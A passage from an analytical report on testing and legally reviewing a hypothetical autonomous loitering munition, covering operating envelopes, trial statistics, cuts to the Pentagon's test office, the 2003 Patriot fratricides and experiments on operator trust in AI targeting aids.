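Newer methods have much better reported results. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) checks each detection by using a second, general-purpose image model to look for the same kind of object in the same place. With the cut-off set to reject 5 per cent of known objects, it still accepted 6.56 per cent of unknown objects as known. But Montoya and colleagues criticise this measure because it leaves out objects that the detector missed.

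*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that standard methods did little better than chance at detecting slight changes to familiar scenes. When the changes were much larger, such as artistic renditions in place of photographs, most methods scored 74 to 76 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Haze or a lower sun may therefore raise the system's error rate without triggering a warning.

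A warning that an image is unfamiliar does not always mean that the classifier is wrong. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a study of radar images, measures unfamiliarity and poor classification separately. A munition could reject a snow-covered tank that it would have recognised correctly, or accept an ordinary image of a bus and mistake it for a troop carrier.

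Some tools analyze a batch of recent images instead of one image at a time. This may reveal a gradual change, such as fading light, that no single image would show, but collecting the batch takes time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore assesses tools on their delay as well as their accuracy. A munition with 20 minutes to search might attack before it had collected enough varied images for the analysis.

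Simple rules about what makes sense in a scene can also catch some errors. Ngu and colleagues used software to learn such rules, for example that a pedestrian and a vehicle should not overlap, and discarded detections that broke them. On the worst weather set, the clear-weather detector's precision rose from 0.16 to 0.54, while the share of objects it found fell only from 0.14 to 0.13. This is a large gain for a simple check, but almost half of the remaining detections were wrong.

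With failure rates like these, a warning is a good reason to hold off, but the lack of one is poor evidence that the munition is inside its envelope. The main limits should depend on what people or simple instruments can measure, such as time, position, camera angle and the height of the sun.

### How an envelope fails in use

An envelope can seem precise but contain limits that nobody can observe. "Visibility of at least 5 kilometres" is measurable, but the nearest weather station may be 60 kilometres behind the front. "No civilians indoors" is even harder to verify, because no camera on the munition can check it. A commander in a hurry may treat such a condition as met because nobody has reported otherwise. One solution is to replace it with an observable condition, such as "no roofed building within 300 metres on images taken that day". If there is no good substitute, the envelope should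 say that an unchecked condition counts as unmet.

Conditions can also change after launch. Wind may raise dust, or a ceasefire may bring people back onto the roads. A line of cars moving at 30 kilometres per hour covers 10 kilometres during a 20-minute search, so families who were well outside the area when the search began could be inside it before the search ended. To rule out such arrivals, the reconnaissance must cover a belt at least 10 kilometres deep around the approved square. A commander who can't survey that much ground can limit the search to five minutes, which reduces the required depth to 2.5 kilometres.

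The limits may also loosen from one version to the next. Suppose that the army finds the ratio of one tank to five civilian vehicles too restrictive and relaxes it to one to ten, then one to 20, then one to 40. If the error rates stay the same, the share of marks that are wrong rises from 5 per cent to about 10, 17 and 30 per cent. Each request might seem modest, especially if the previous limit had caused no known problems. If the new version also had better software, the army might be tempted to relax several limits at once before anyone had tested the combination.

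A lack of known problems is weak evidence that a limit can be relaxed, because after an attack by Version 4 there may be no link to send back pictures and no friendly soldiers nearby to inspect the wreck. Before relaxing a limit, the army should find out what the earlier attacks hit, from later reconnaissance or from people on the ground, and count any unidentified vehicle as a possible mistake.

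## Testing how often the system errs

Once an army has set Version 4's operating envelope, testers have to measure how often the software, operating within that envelope, mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. Even if it makes no mistakes during testing, they need 299 trials to show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-target rate is below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. Few armies can stage that many encounters with real vehicles for every new version, so they rely partly on simulation and on results from earlier versions, both of which can be misleading.

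### From the envelope to a test programme

Testers first divide the envelope by the conditions that might affect the software. For Version 4's square of desert, they could separate a low sun from a high one, slight haze from clear air, and sand from gravel. The edges of the envelope deserve the most attention because accuracy is probably lowest there. A few tests just outside it would also help show what happens when a commander misjudges the haze.

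Testers cannot try every combination of conditions that an autonomous weapon might meet. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces among the factors, and estimates that they could easily produce billions or trillions of combinations. Statisticians reduce the number of tests by choosing combinations that together include every possible pair of settings. For four factors with three settings each, nine of the 81 combinations are enough. Those nine would expose a fault that appears whenever haze and a low sun coincide, but could miss one that appears only when the ground is also gravel.

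Testers then write scenarios for each condition. Each scenario specifies in advance the vehicles, their routes, the timing, any jamming and what the munition should do. For a munition that hunts tanks, the most revealing civilian vehicles are those that look like tanks, such as bulldozers and excavators. Testers should report results for these vehicles separately, because a test with many of them would overstate the error rate in ordinary traffic.

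The scenarios go through several stages, each more realistic and more expensive than the last.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition model alone | Recorded images | Error rates for each type of vehicle |
| Simulation of the whole munition | The software | Failures in unusual combinations, over very many runs |
| Software on the munition's own computer, with simulated images | The software and the computer | Decisions that come too late |
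| Flights over a test range | The munition and the vehicles | Effects of vibration, heat, dust and radio interference |
| Operational trials | The munition, its crew and the units around it | Errors when soldiers use it as the army intends |

The Department of Defense advises testers to alternate between large batches of cheap, less accurate tests and small numbers of expensive, accurate ones. Testers run simulations in large batches to find the conditions in which the software begins to fail, then conduct live flights in those conditions. If the live results disagree with the simulated ones, the simulation usually contains a wrong assumption, which engineers correct before running the batch again.

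On a test range, Version 4 could carry an inert warhead, record which vehicle it would attack and then break off. One flight could include dozens of encounters this way. But the camera's view changes quickly during a dive, and the tracker might jump to another vehicle, so some flights have to continue until the weapon hits an empty vehicle.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that the software's true false-target rate is *p* and that testers show it *n* civilian vehicles. If the trials are independent, the chance that it makes no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To support a limit of *p* at 95 per cent confidence, testers choose *n* so that software with that error rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

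(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1 per cent, this is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so testers need 299 trials. For 0.1 per cent they need 2,995. A good approximation is 3/*p*. Version 4 would need a rate of 0.01 per cent in a busy town, which requires almost 30,000 trials without an error.

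One error raises the number considerably. Testers must now add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 1 per cent, the smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473. With two errors, it is 628.

Testers must decide in advance how many errors they will allow. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one error, and extend the test to 473 because the formula permits one error in that many. Software with a true error rate of 1 per cent would then have two ways to pass, which would raise its chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent. A test can continue in stages, but the plan must set the rules for stopping and adjust the numbers to match. Similarly, if a supplier submits five versions in turn, each with a true error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one passes a 299-trial test is about 22 per cent.

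The zero-error test also often fails software that meets the limit. A model with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would pass only 22 per cent of the time. A larger test that allows a few errors would pass such software more often without relaxing the limit.

Each condition that needs its own error limit also needs its own full set of trials. Ten conditions require 2,990 trials for a limit of 1 per cent in each, and 29,950 for 0.1 per cent. At 20 encounters a day (an illustrative figure, like the munition's other test figures below), the smaller programme takes 150 days and the larger one about four years. Spreading 299 trials across the ten conditions would leave about 30 for each, and 30 trials without an error support a limit no lower than 9.5 per cent.

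The number of trials needed also depends on what the army does with a mixed result. If it fields Version 4 only when all ten conditions pass, 299 trials per condition are enough. But it may prefer to approve whichever conditions pass and exclude the rest. In that case, if the true error rate were 1 per cent in all ten, the chance that at least one would pass by luck with 299 trials each would be about 40 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, testers would need 528 trials per condition.

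A useful test report gives the number of trials, the number of errors and the upper confidence limit for each condition.

| Condition | Civilian vehicles shown | Errors | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sun, clear air | 473 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| High sun, slight haze | 299 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Low sun, clear air | 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Low sun, slight haze | 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |

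The rows combined have three errors in 1,102 trials, which supports a limit of about 0.7 per cent. A supplier could quote that figure accurately, although only two of the four conditions meet the 1 per cent requirement. The last row has no errors but the weakest evidence. The report should keep the false-target rate separate from the share of attacks that would hit civilian vehicles, because that share depends on how many military vehicles are in the area.

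### Why 300 trials may count as 40

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the conditions of use. Test ranges make both assumptions doubtful.

Suppose that a range has 20 civilian vehicles and the munition flies past each of them 15 times. If it recognises a particular bulldozer correctly on the first pass, it will probably do so on the next 14. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

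*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of passes per vehicle and *r* is the correlation between results for the same vehicle. With 300 passes and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 38. A perfect score then supports a limit of about 8 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent that 300 independent trials would support. More passes over the same 20 vehicles would hardly help, so testers should spend their money on borrowing more vehicles.

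Trials are unrepresentative if their mix of conditions differs from the mix in use. If the software errs on 0.2 per cent of civilian vehicles in clear air and 3 per cent in haze, a test with 90 per cent of its trials in clear air would give an error rate of about 0.5 per cent. In a place where half the encounters occur in haze, the rate would be 1.6 per cent. Testers can correct for this by weighting the results if they know how often haze occurs there.

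Differences that nobody recorded are harder to correct for. The civilian lorries on a military range may all be empty, well maintained and driven by people who know the route. Soldiers may also find new uses for the weapon after the tests. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. People were still guiding that bomb and could adapt, but Version 4's software might not handle a comparable change, and the earlier trials would not show whether it could.

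### What simulation can add

A simulator could test Version 4 on a million vehicles. If Version 4 made no errors, the formula would put the upper confidence limit on its error rate at about 0.0003 per cent, but only for simulated vehicles. The limit allows for chance in the choice of runs, but not for flaws in the simulator, such as unrealistic dust or a type of lorry that the programmers left out.

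Engineers check a simulator by recreating live trials in it and comparing the results. The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average, because a simulator can match the average flight but show too little variation between flights. It also recommends using government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation independent of the developer's goals, and running the weapon's actual software in them where possible.

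Rare errors are a poor basis for comparing the simulator with live trials. The munition would have a 90 per cent chance of making no errors on 100 real vehicles if its true error rate were 0.1 per cent, and still a 37 per cent chance if the rate were 1 per cent. Testers learn more from quantities that vary on every flight, such as the distance at which the software first detects a vehicle or the score it assigns. They can also test in deliberately difficult conditions, where errors are more common. If the simulator predicts that the software will miss 30 of 100 tanks in thick haze, between about 21 and 39 misses in live trials would be consistent with the prediction. Fifty would mean that the simulator models haze incorrectly. Even a good match supports using the simulator only for conditions like those in the live trials.

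Some mismatches have mundane causes. The guidebook warns that simulation platforms handle rotation differently, which makes them harder to connect. More detailed physics also slows the simulation down. Some decision software works properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation to fit in more runs can make the results less realistic.

Simulation is particularly good at finding failures. A search program can vary the sun, the angle and the vehicle's position, keep the variants that bring the software closest to an error, and vary them again. If it finds 40 failures in 10,000 attempts, that doesn't mean the error rate is 0.4 per cent, because the search selects for difficult cases and most real encounters would be easier. Engineers can use the 40 cases to decide what to fix, and planners can use them to decide what to exclude from the envelope. Finding no failures would be encouraging,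 but it wouldn't establish a rate either.

To estimate a system's error rate, testers need to sample encounters as they would occur in use, or correct for the difference. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes treating each simulated run as a trial that either succeeds or fails. Estimating the probability of a rare event precisely then takes a very large number of runs. Testers can reduce this number with importance sampling, running more of the difficult cases and giving each one less weight in the result.

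For example, suppose that glare affects 1 per cent of real encounters but testers include it in half of their 1,000 runs. The software makes 50 errors in the 500 runs with glare and one in the 500 without. The raw error rate is 5.1 per cent. Weighting each group by how often it occurs in use gives

(0.01 × 10%) + (0.99 × 0.2%) ≈ 0.3%

The method saves many runs, but its estimate depends on the 1 per cent figure for how often glare occurs. If an enemy learned to attack with the sun behind its vehicles, glare would become much more common and the estimate would be too low.

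Live trials are the main way to discover problems that nobody thought to simulate. The shock of launch might knock the camera slightly out of focus, or the radio might interfere with satellite navigation. Problems might also arise when engineers convert the recognition model to run on the munition's small computer. This often involves compressing the model, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to consider the effects. Live trials also have gaps, because testers can't put real civilians in danger or obtain the enemy's latest jammer.

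### Reusing evidence from earlier versions

An army that updates its software every few weeks cannot repeat a 150-day programme each time. It can reuse some of the earlier evidence if it knows what has changed.

Regression tests rerun old scenarios on the new version to check that it still handles them correctly. Testers should compare the two versions case by case as well as in total. The total would stay the same, for example, if the new version corrected 12 of the old version's 20 errors on 3,000 images but made 12 new ones, all on images of buses. Running these tests throughout development also saves work because, as Wood and Hamilton point out, engineers who discover a defect only when a system is ready to deploy have to redo every iteration built on that defect.

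A fixed set of test images becomes less informative with use. Even if developers never see the images, they learn from each result which changes improve the score, and the software gradually becomes better at that test than at the task. Testers therefore need to keep adding images that no earlier version has been tested on.

Test results for a component can carry over to a new version if both the component and what it has to do stay the same. Version 4 has Version 3's warhead, so the measurements of the warhead's fragments remain valid. The camera is also the same, but if Version 4 searches from a lower height, it will see vehicles from angles that the earlier tests did not cover. A retrained recognition model is a changed component even if engineers add no new images, because, according to the Department of Defense's manual, several training runs on the same data can produce different models.

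Bayesian statistics offers a way to give old results partial credit. Testers start with a "prior", a description of how plausible each error rate is before the new test, and update it with the new results. If they treat every rate as equally plausible at the outset and then see no errors in either version, the probability that the true rate exceeds *p* is

(1 − *p*)<sup>1 + *wn*<sub>old</sub> + *n*<sub>new</sub></sup>

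Here *w* is the weight of each old trial, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (count it fully). Suppose the old model made no errors in 299 trials and the army wants to be 95 per cent sure that the new model's error rate is at most 1 per cent. With a weight of 0.3, the old trials count as about 90, and testers need 208 new ones. With a weight of 0.5, they need 148. They need 298 if they ignore the old trials and none if they count them fully, which would be reckless for a retrained model.

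No formula can determine the right weight, so people with no stake in the delivery date should set it before the new test begins. They should base it on how similarly the old and new models behaved after past retraining, and lower it, perhaps to zero, if the new model starts making errors that the old one did not.

### Why Version 3's record does not clear Version 4

Suppose Version 3 has flown past 1,000 civilian vehicles in trials. Its software proposed ten of them as targets, operators rejected nine, and the munition attacked one, so the whole system's attack rate was 0.1 per cent. Version 4 has the same recognition model but no operator to reject its choices, so it would attack all ten. A supplier that offered Version 3's attack rate as evidence for Version 4 would understate the risk tenfold.

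Even the count of ten false proposals may understate the error rate. Version 3's operators might have turned back when the light was poor, so the software never processed the worst images. Version 3 also kept filming while it waited for approval and could correct a doubtful first identification, whereas Version 4 might attack after a single second. If an operator mistakenly approved an attack on a civilian vehicle and nobody inspected the wreck, the trial record may also list that attack as a success.

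Some of the evidence remains useful. If testers saved the original images and independently established what each vehicle was, they can run Version 4's software on the images and count the errors. The images can't show how Version 4 chooses between several vehicles or whether it stops at the end of its approved time, because Version 3 never did either without an operator. Testing those functions requires trials of Version 4 as a complete system. Trials of how well operators catch false proposals are a separate test of Version 3.

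### American guidance on testing

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets Pentagon rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as Version 4's recognition model does. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, because the test procedures for them are not yet mature. If engineers used reinforcement learning to teach the munition how to search an area, the manual would not cover the munition's search behaviour.

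The manual's strongest provision concerns test data. Developers train a model on one data set, tune it on another, and share a third with testers so that both measure performance consistently. The testers also keep an independent set that they never give to the developers. This set must share no examples with the other sets and must include some that are unlike the training data. Programme managers must decide which events after fielding will trigger further testing, and testers must support ways of returning to an earlier version if problems appear.

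However, the manual leaves the operational test agencies to define what makes a test adequate, so two agencies could both follow it and choose very different numbers of trials for the same weapon.

Developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system, has its own guidebooks. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025. In June, Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, presented the guidebook's advice on subjects such as training data, synthetic data and how much of a model testers can see, and invited volunteers to work on a second version. The guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September. It is explicitly not a directive, and it contains no claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success.

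### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), he said that a review had found redundant functions and that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

Accounts of the office's original size differ. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, puts the original size at 126 authorised civilian posts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists posts by division in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). They total 89 in May 2025, 30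 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare division, which would probably oversee an army munition like Version 4, shrank from 19 posts to four, then grew to five.

CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the cuts had also halted all work for the office at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the research centre that supplied its analytical support.

With fewer people, DOT&E oversees fewer weapons. Its list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO says several factors contributed. Coverage is especially thin for weapons that the services buy through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. Scanlon reports that the list included only 15 of about 110 such efforts in February 2026, and that DOT&E staff warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid legally required tests. A new loitering munition could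 easily be left off the list.

Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO was more worried. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports its findings that some remaining staff had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". For a weapon like Version 4, such a shortfall could be a confidence limit calculated from 300 passes over the same 20 vehicles. A reviewer with the right training would notice this quickly if they had time to look.

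Congress has mostly responded with warnings and proposals. In January 2026, lawmakers praised the office in a statement accompanying the defence spending bill, but the statement was not legally binding (Bloomberg Government, *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth*, 2026). In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to complain that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Without those reports, outsiders are much less likely to spot a weak test.

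Arms Control Today reported that the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would give DOT&E the added task of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The December text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for DOT&E, the availability of DOT&E's annual reports, and a repository for test data. GAO had asked Congress to consider the office's leadership posts and the need for such a repository. The bill has not become law.

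## Checking that human supervision works

A lawyer may approve Version 3 of the loitering munition because an operator checks every vehicle before an attack. That reasoning depends on operators noticing when the software is wrong, which no test of the recognition model can establish. Operational tests of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, and the army similarly assumed that operators would make up for this. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the army's human-factors work on the system, found that nobody had verified the assumption in testing.

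A legal review that relies on human approval has to include evidence about the approval itself. The US told the UN expert group that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgement over the use of force (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

### What the operator's check is worth

Suppose that Version 3's software wrongly marks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets, and that operators catch 80 per cent of those errors. (These figures are illustrative, as are all the munition's figures below.) If *f* is the false-target rate and *c* is the catch rate, the share of civilian vehicles wrongly approved for attack is

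*f*(1 − *c*) = 1% × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2%

Out of 10,000 civilian vehicles, the software marks 100 as targets, and operators approve attacks on 20 of those. Version 4 uses the same classifier but attacks without operator approval, so it attacks all 100, five times as many.

Errors rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). This factor was ten in the earlier trial record, where operators had caught nine errors in ten, but it would be only two if they had caught half. A small rise can therefore mislead reviewers. A programme office could show that Version 4 makes hardly more errors than Version 3 did, but only because supervision of Version 3 never worked.

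Testers need to measure how many genuine targets operators approve as well as how many errors they catch, because an operator who rejected every proposal would catch every error. In the earlier example of a town where one vehicle in 200 is military, the software marked 95 military vehicles and 199 civilian ones. If operators approve 95 per cent of the military vehicles and catch 80 per cent of the errors, they approve about 90 military vehicles and 40 civilian ones. The check raises the share of attacks that are correct from 32 to 69 per cent. Nearly one attack in three would still hit a civilian vehicle, so a human check can't make up for a badly chosen operating envelope.

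### What operators need

To catch errors, operators need information, time, an understanding of the system, and an effective way to refuse. In *Autonomous weapon systems*, the British campaign group Article 36 (2017) proposes similar questions for weapons reviews, such as what the system reports back to the commander and whether the commander can deactivate it or change its limits after launch. The answers differ for each version of the munition.

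| Version | Information | Time | Understanding | Way to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Video sharp enough to tell military from civilian vehicles | The search and the dive | The warhead's effects and the delay in the video | Steer away |
| 2 | The same, plus the state of the radio link | Enough to check before the link may fail | How the tracker can jump to another vehicle | Withhold the order; abort while the link works |
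| 3 | The original video and the surroundings, as well as the software's label | Enough for each proposal, even when several arrive together | Which vehicles the software confuses, and in what conditions | Reject as easily as approve; no answer means no attack |
| 4 | For the commander, civilian presence and test results; for the operator, live video of the chosen vehicle | For the commander, before launch; for the operator, until the munition can no longer turn away | Error rates across the whole operating envelope | Refuse to launch; abort while the link works |

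An abort button can satisfy a checklist and still be nearly useless. In the earlier example, Version 4's dive took 12 seconds, and the operator had to press the button at least four seconds before impact. If the operator learns which vehicle the weapon has chosen only when the dive begins, they have eight seconds to look, decide and press the button, or seven if the video arrives a second late.

Operators can also find it difficult to reject a proposal for reasons unrelated to the screen. If a unit counts rejected proposals as missed opportunities, operators will learn to approve doubtful ones. Reviewers should look at how commanders treat an operator who rejects a proposal that later proves correct.

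### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the army originally advised against automatic mode but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step.

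The first shooting, on 22 March 2003, killed both crew members of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.

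The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to identify it and received no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

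The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, although Hawley's 2007 review puts it at under ten seconds. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They had the authority to refuse to fire, but almost nothing in front of them gave them a reason to, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

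After this accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired. The second shooting happened under that arrangement on 2 April, when a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

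The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a somewhat different account from Central Command, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Two batteries and the centre had all mistaken the aircraft for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. Adding people to a decision therefore helps less if they all rely on similar data. Two operators who each independently catch 80 per cent of errors would together miss only 4 per cent, but if the second usually defers to the first, the pair would miss almost 20 per cent, as one operator would alone.

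The changes made afterwards were substantial but incomplete. The US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The US Army added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch, included similar incidents in training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. In Britain, the head of the air force's Strike Command recommended a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

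The army also tested new software and a new coordination centre for Patriot battalions, but crews in the test still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley wrote in 2017 that this still happened in operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. Training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered their work on Patriot.

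Patriot's history also resembles the munition's. Over 25 years, upgrades gradually turned its operators from controllers into supervisors, but human-factors specialists kept assessing it much like a manual system. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. By that standard, poor training could turn Version 3 into Version 4 without any upgrade.

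### How workload and trust lower the catch rate

The 80 per cent catch rate depends partly on how many munitions each operator supervises. Suppose that an operator needs 20 seconds to examine a proposal and that each munition makes one every two minutes. One munition leaves plenty of time, six keep the operator busy without a break, and 12 leave ten seconds for each proposal. Armies have a strong incentive to give each operator more to supervise. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an American exercise in which 20 people using an AI-enabled system did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. The software did much of the work, but far fewer people were available to notice a mistake.

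Too little work can also be a problem. The general who asked for a study of the Patriot shootings described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at staying alert through long, uneventful periods, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

Operators trust software more when it is usually right. Where half the vehicles are military, Version 3 would make 9,500 correct proposals for every 100 wrong ones, so an operator might approve dozens in a row before meeting an error. A better classifier makes errors rarer still, so operators may catch a smaller share of them. If engineers halved the false-target rate to 0.5 per cent but the catch rate fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the share of civilian vehicles wrongly approved as targets would rise from 0.2 to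 0.25 per cent.

### Experiments on trust in military AI

Militaries have to worry about both automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

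*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest early experiment in this area, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human or an AI system, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more experience tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced. Participants' answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. If an army tells operators that Version 3 of a weapon system passed its tests, they might therefore be less likely to catch the system's mistakes.

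Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The experiment can distinguish the two mistakes because participants answer before they receive advice. Switching from a correct answer to the algorithm's wrong one shows automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice may show aversion to the algorithm. The cadets were less prone to these biases than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

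This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The public answered at least two years earlier, when AI tools were less familiar. The cadets were also volunteers from one course, and the typical cadet finished in 12 minutes, so their results are weak evidence of how operators would perform in the sixth hour of a shift. Version 3's operators also see the software's answer before forming their own, which reverses the order used in the study.

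The Israeli study *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, tested 2,015 military personnel from Israel in two experiments with a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. Its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This challenges the usual fear of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026) by one of the researchers says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. It also says that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence, which is a fair criticism.

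However, operators who are reluctant to approve a machine's proposals may not be good at spotting the wrong ones. An operator might reject a third of all proposals and still approve one that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The study also found that explaining the AI system's reasoning reduced aversion. For Version 3, that would help if operators approved more genuine targets, but it would do harm if plausible explanations also persuaded them to approve more errors. Only a test that includes known errors can show whether explanations have that harmful effect.

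Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review of research on automation bias, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the concern about better classifiers. The experiments suggest that people may trust a system too much or too little depending on their experience, the task and how others describe the system. An army therefore can't rely on a catch rate measured with another weapon or another group of people.

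### A trial of the operators

The most direct test is to give operators a mixture of correct and incorrect proposals without telling them which are which. Testers should take the incorrect ones mainly from mistakes that Version 3's software has made, because an image that the software misidentifies may well mislead a person too. If testers invented obvious errors, such as a tractor labelled as a tank, operators would catch more of them than they would in real use.

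Planting errors more often shortens the test but makes it less realistic. If one proposal in 96 is wrong, as in the example where half the vehicles are military, operators would have to examine 9,600 proposals to encounter 100 errors, which would take 320 hours of operator time at two minutes per proposal. Making one proposal in ten wrong would reduce this to about 33 hours, but operators would soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would in the field. Testers could run most sessions at the higher error rate and some at the realistic one to measure how much the rate affects operators' checking.

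Tests of human supervision should match the pace and conditions of real use, with full shifts, radio traffic, other duties, poor video and occasional loss of the link. The crews should be trained as ordinary crews will be, rather than chosen from the developer's best demonstrators. Hawley found that crews preparing for the 2006 Patriot test had completed their training without reaching the required performance, which made the results harder to interpret. He also criticised testers for relying on questionnaires, because operators who are new to a system often do not know what they have missed.

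A report on Version 3 might look like this.

| Condition | Errors planted | Errors caught | Median decision time | Civilian vehicles wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One munition, first hour | 100 | 80 | 14 seconds | 0.20% |
| One munition, sixth hour | 100 | 68 | 9 seconds | 0.32% |
| Six munitions, sixth hour | 100 | 41 | 4 seconds | 0.59% |

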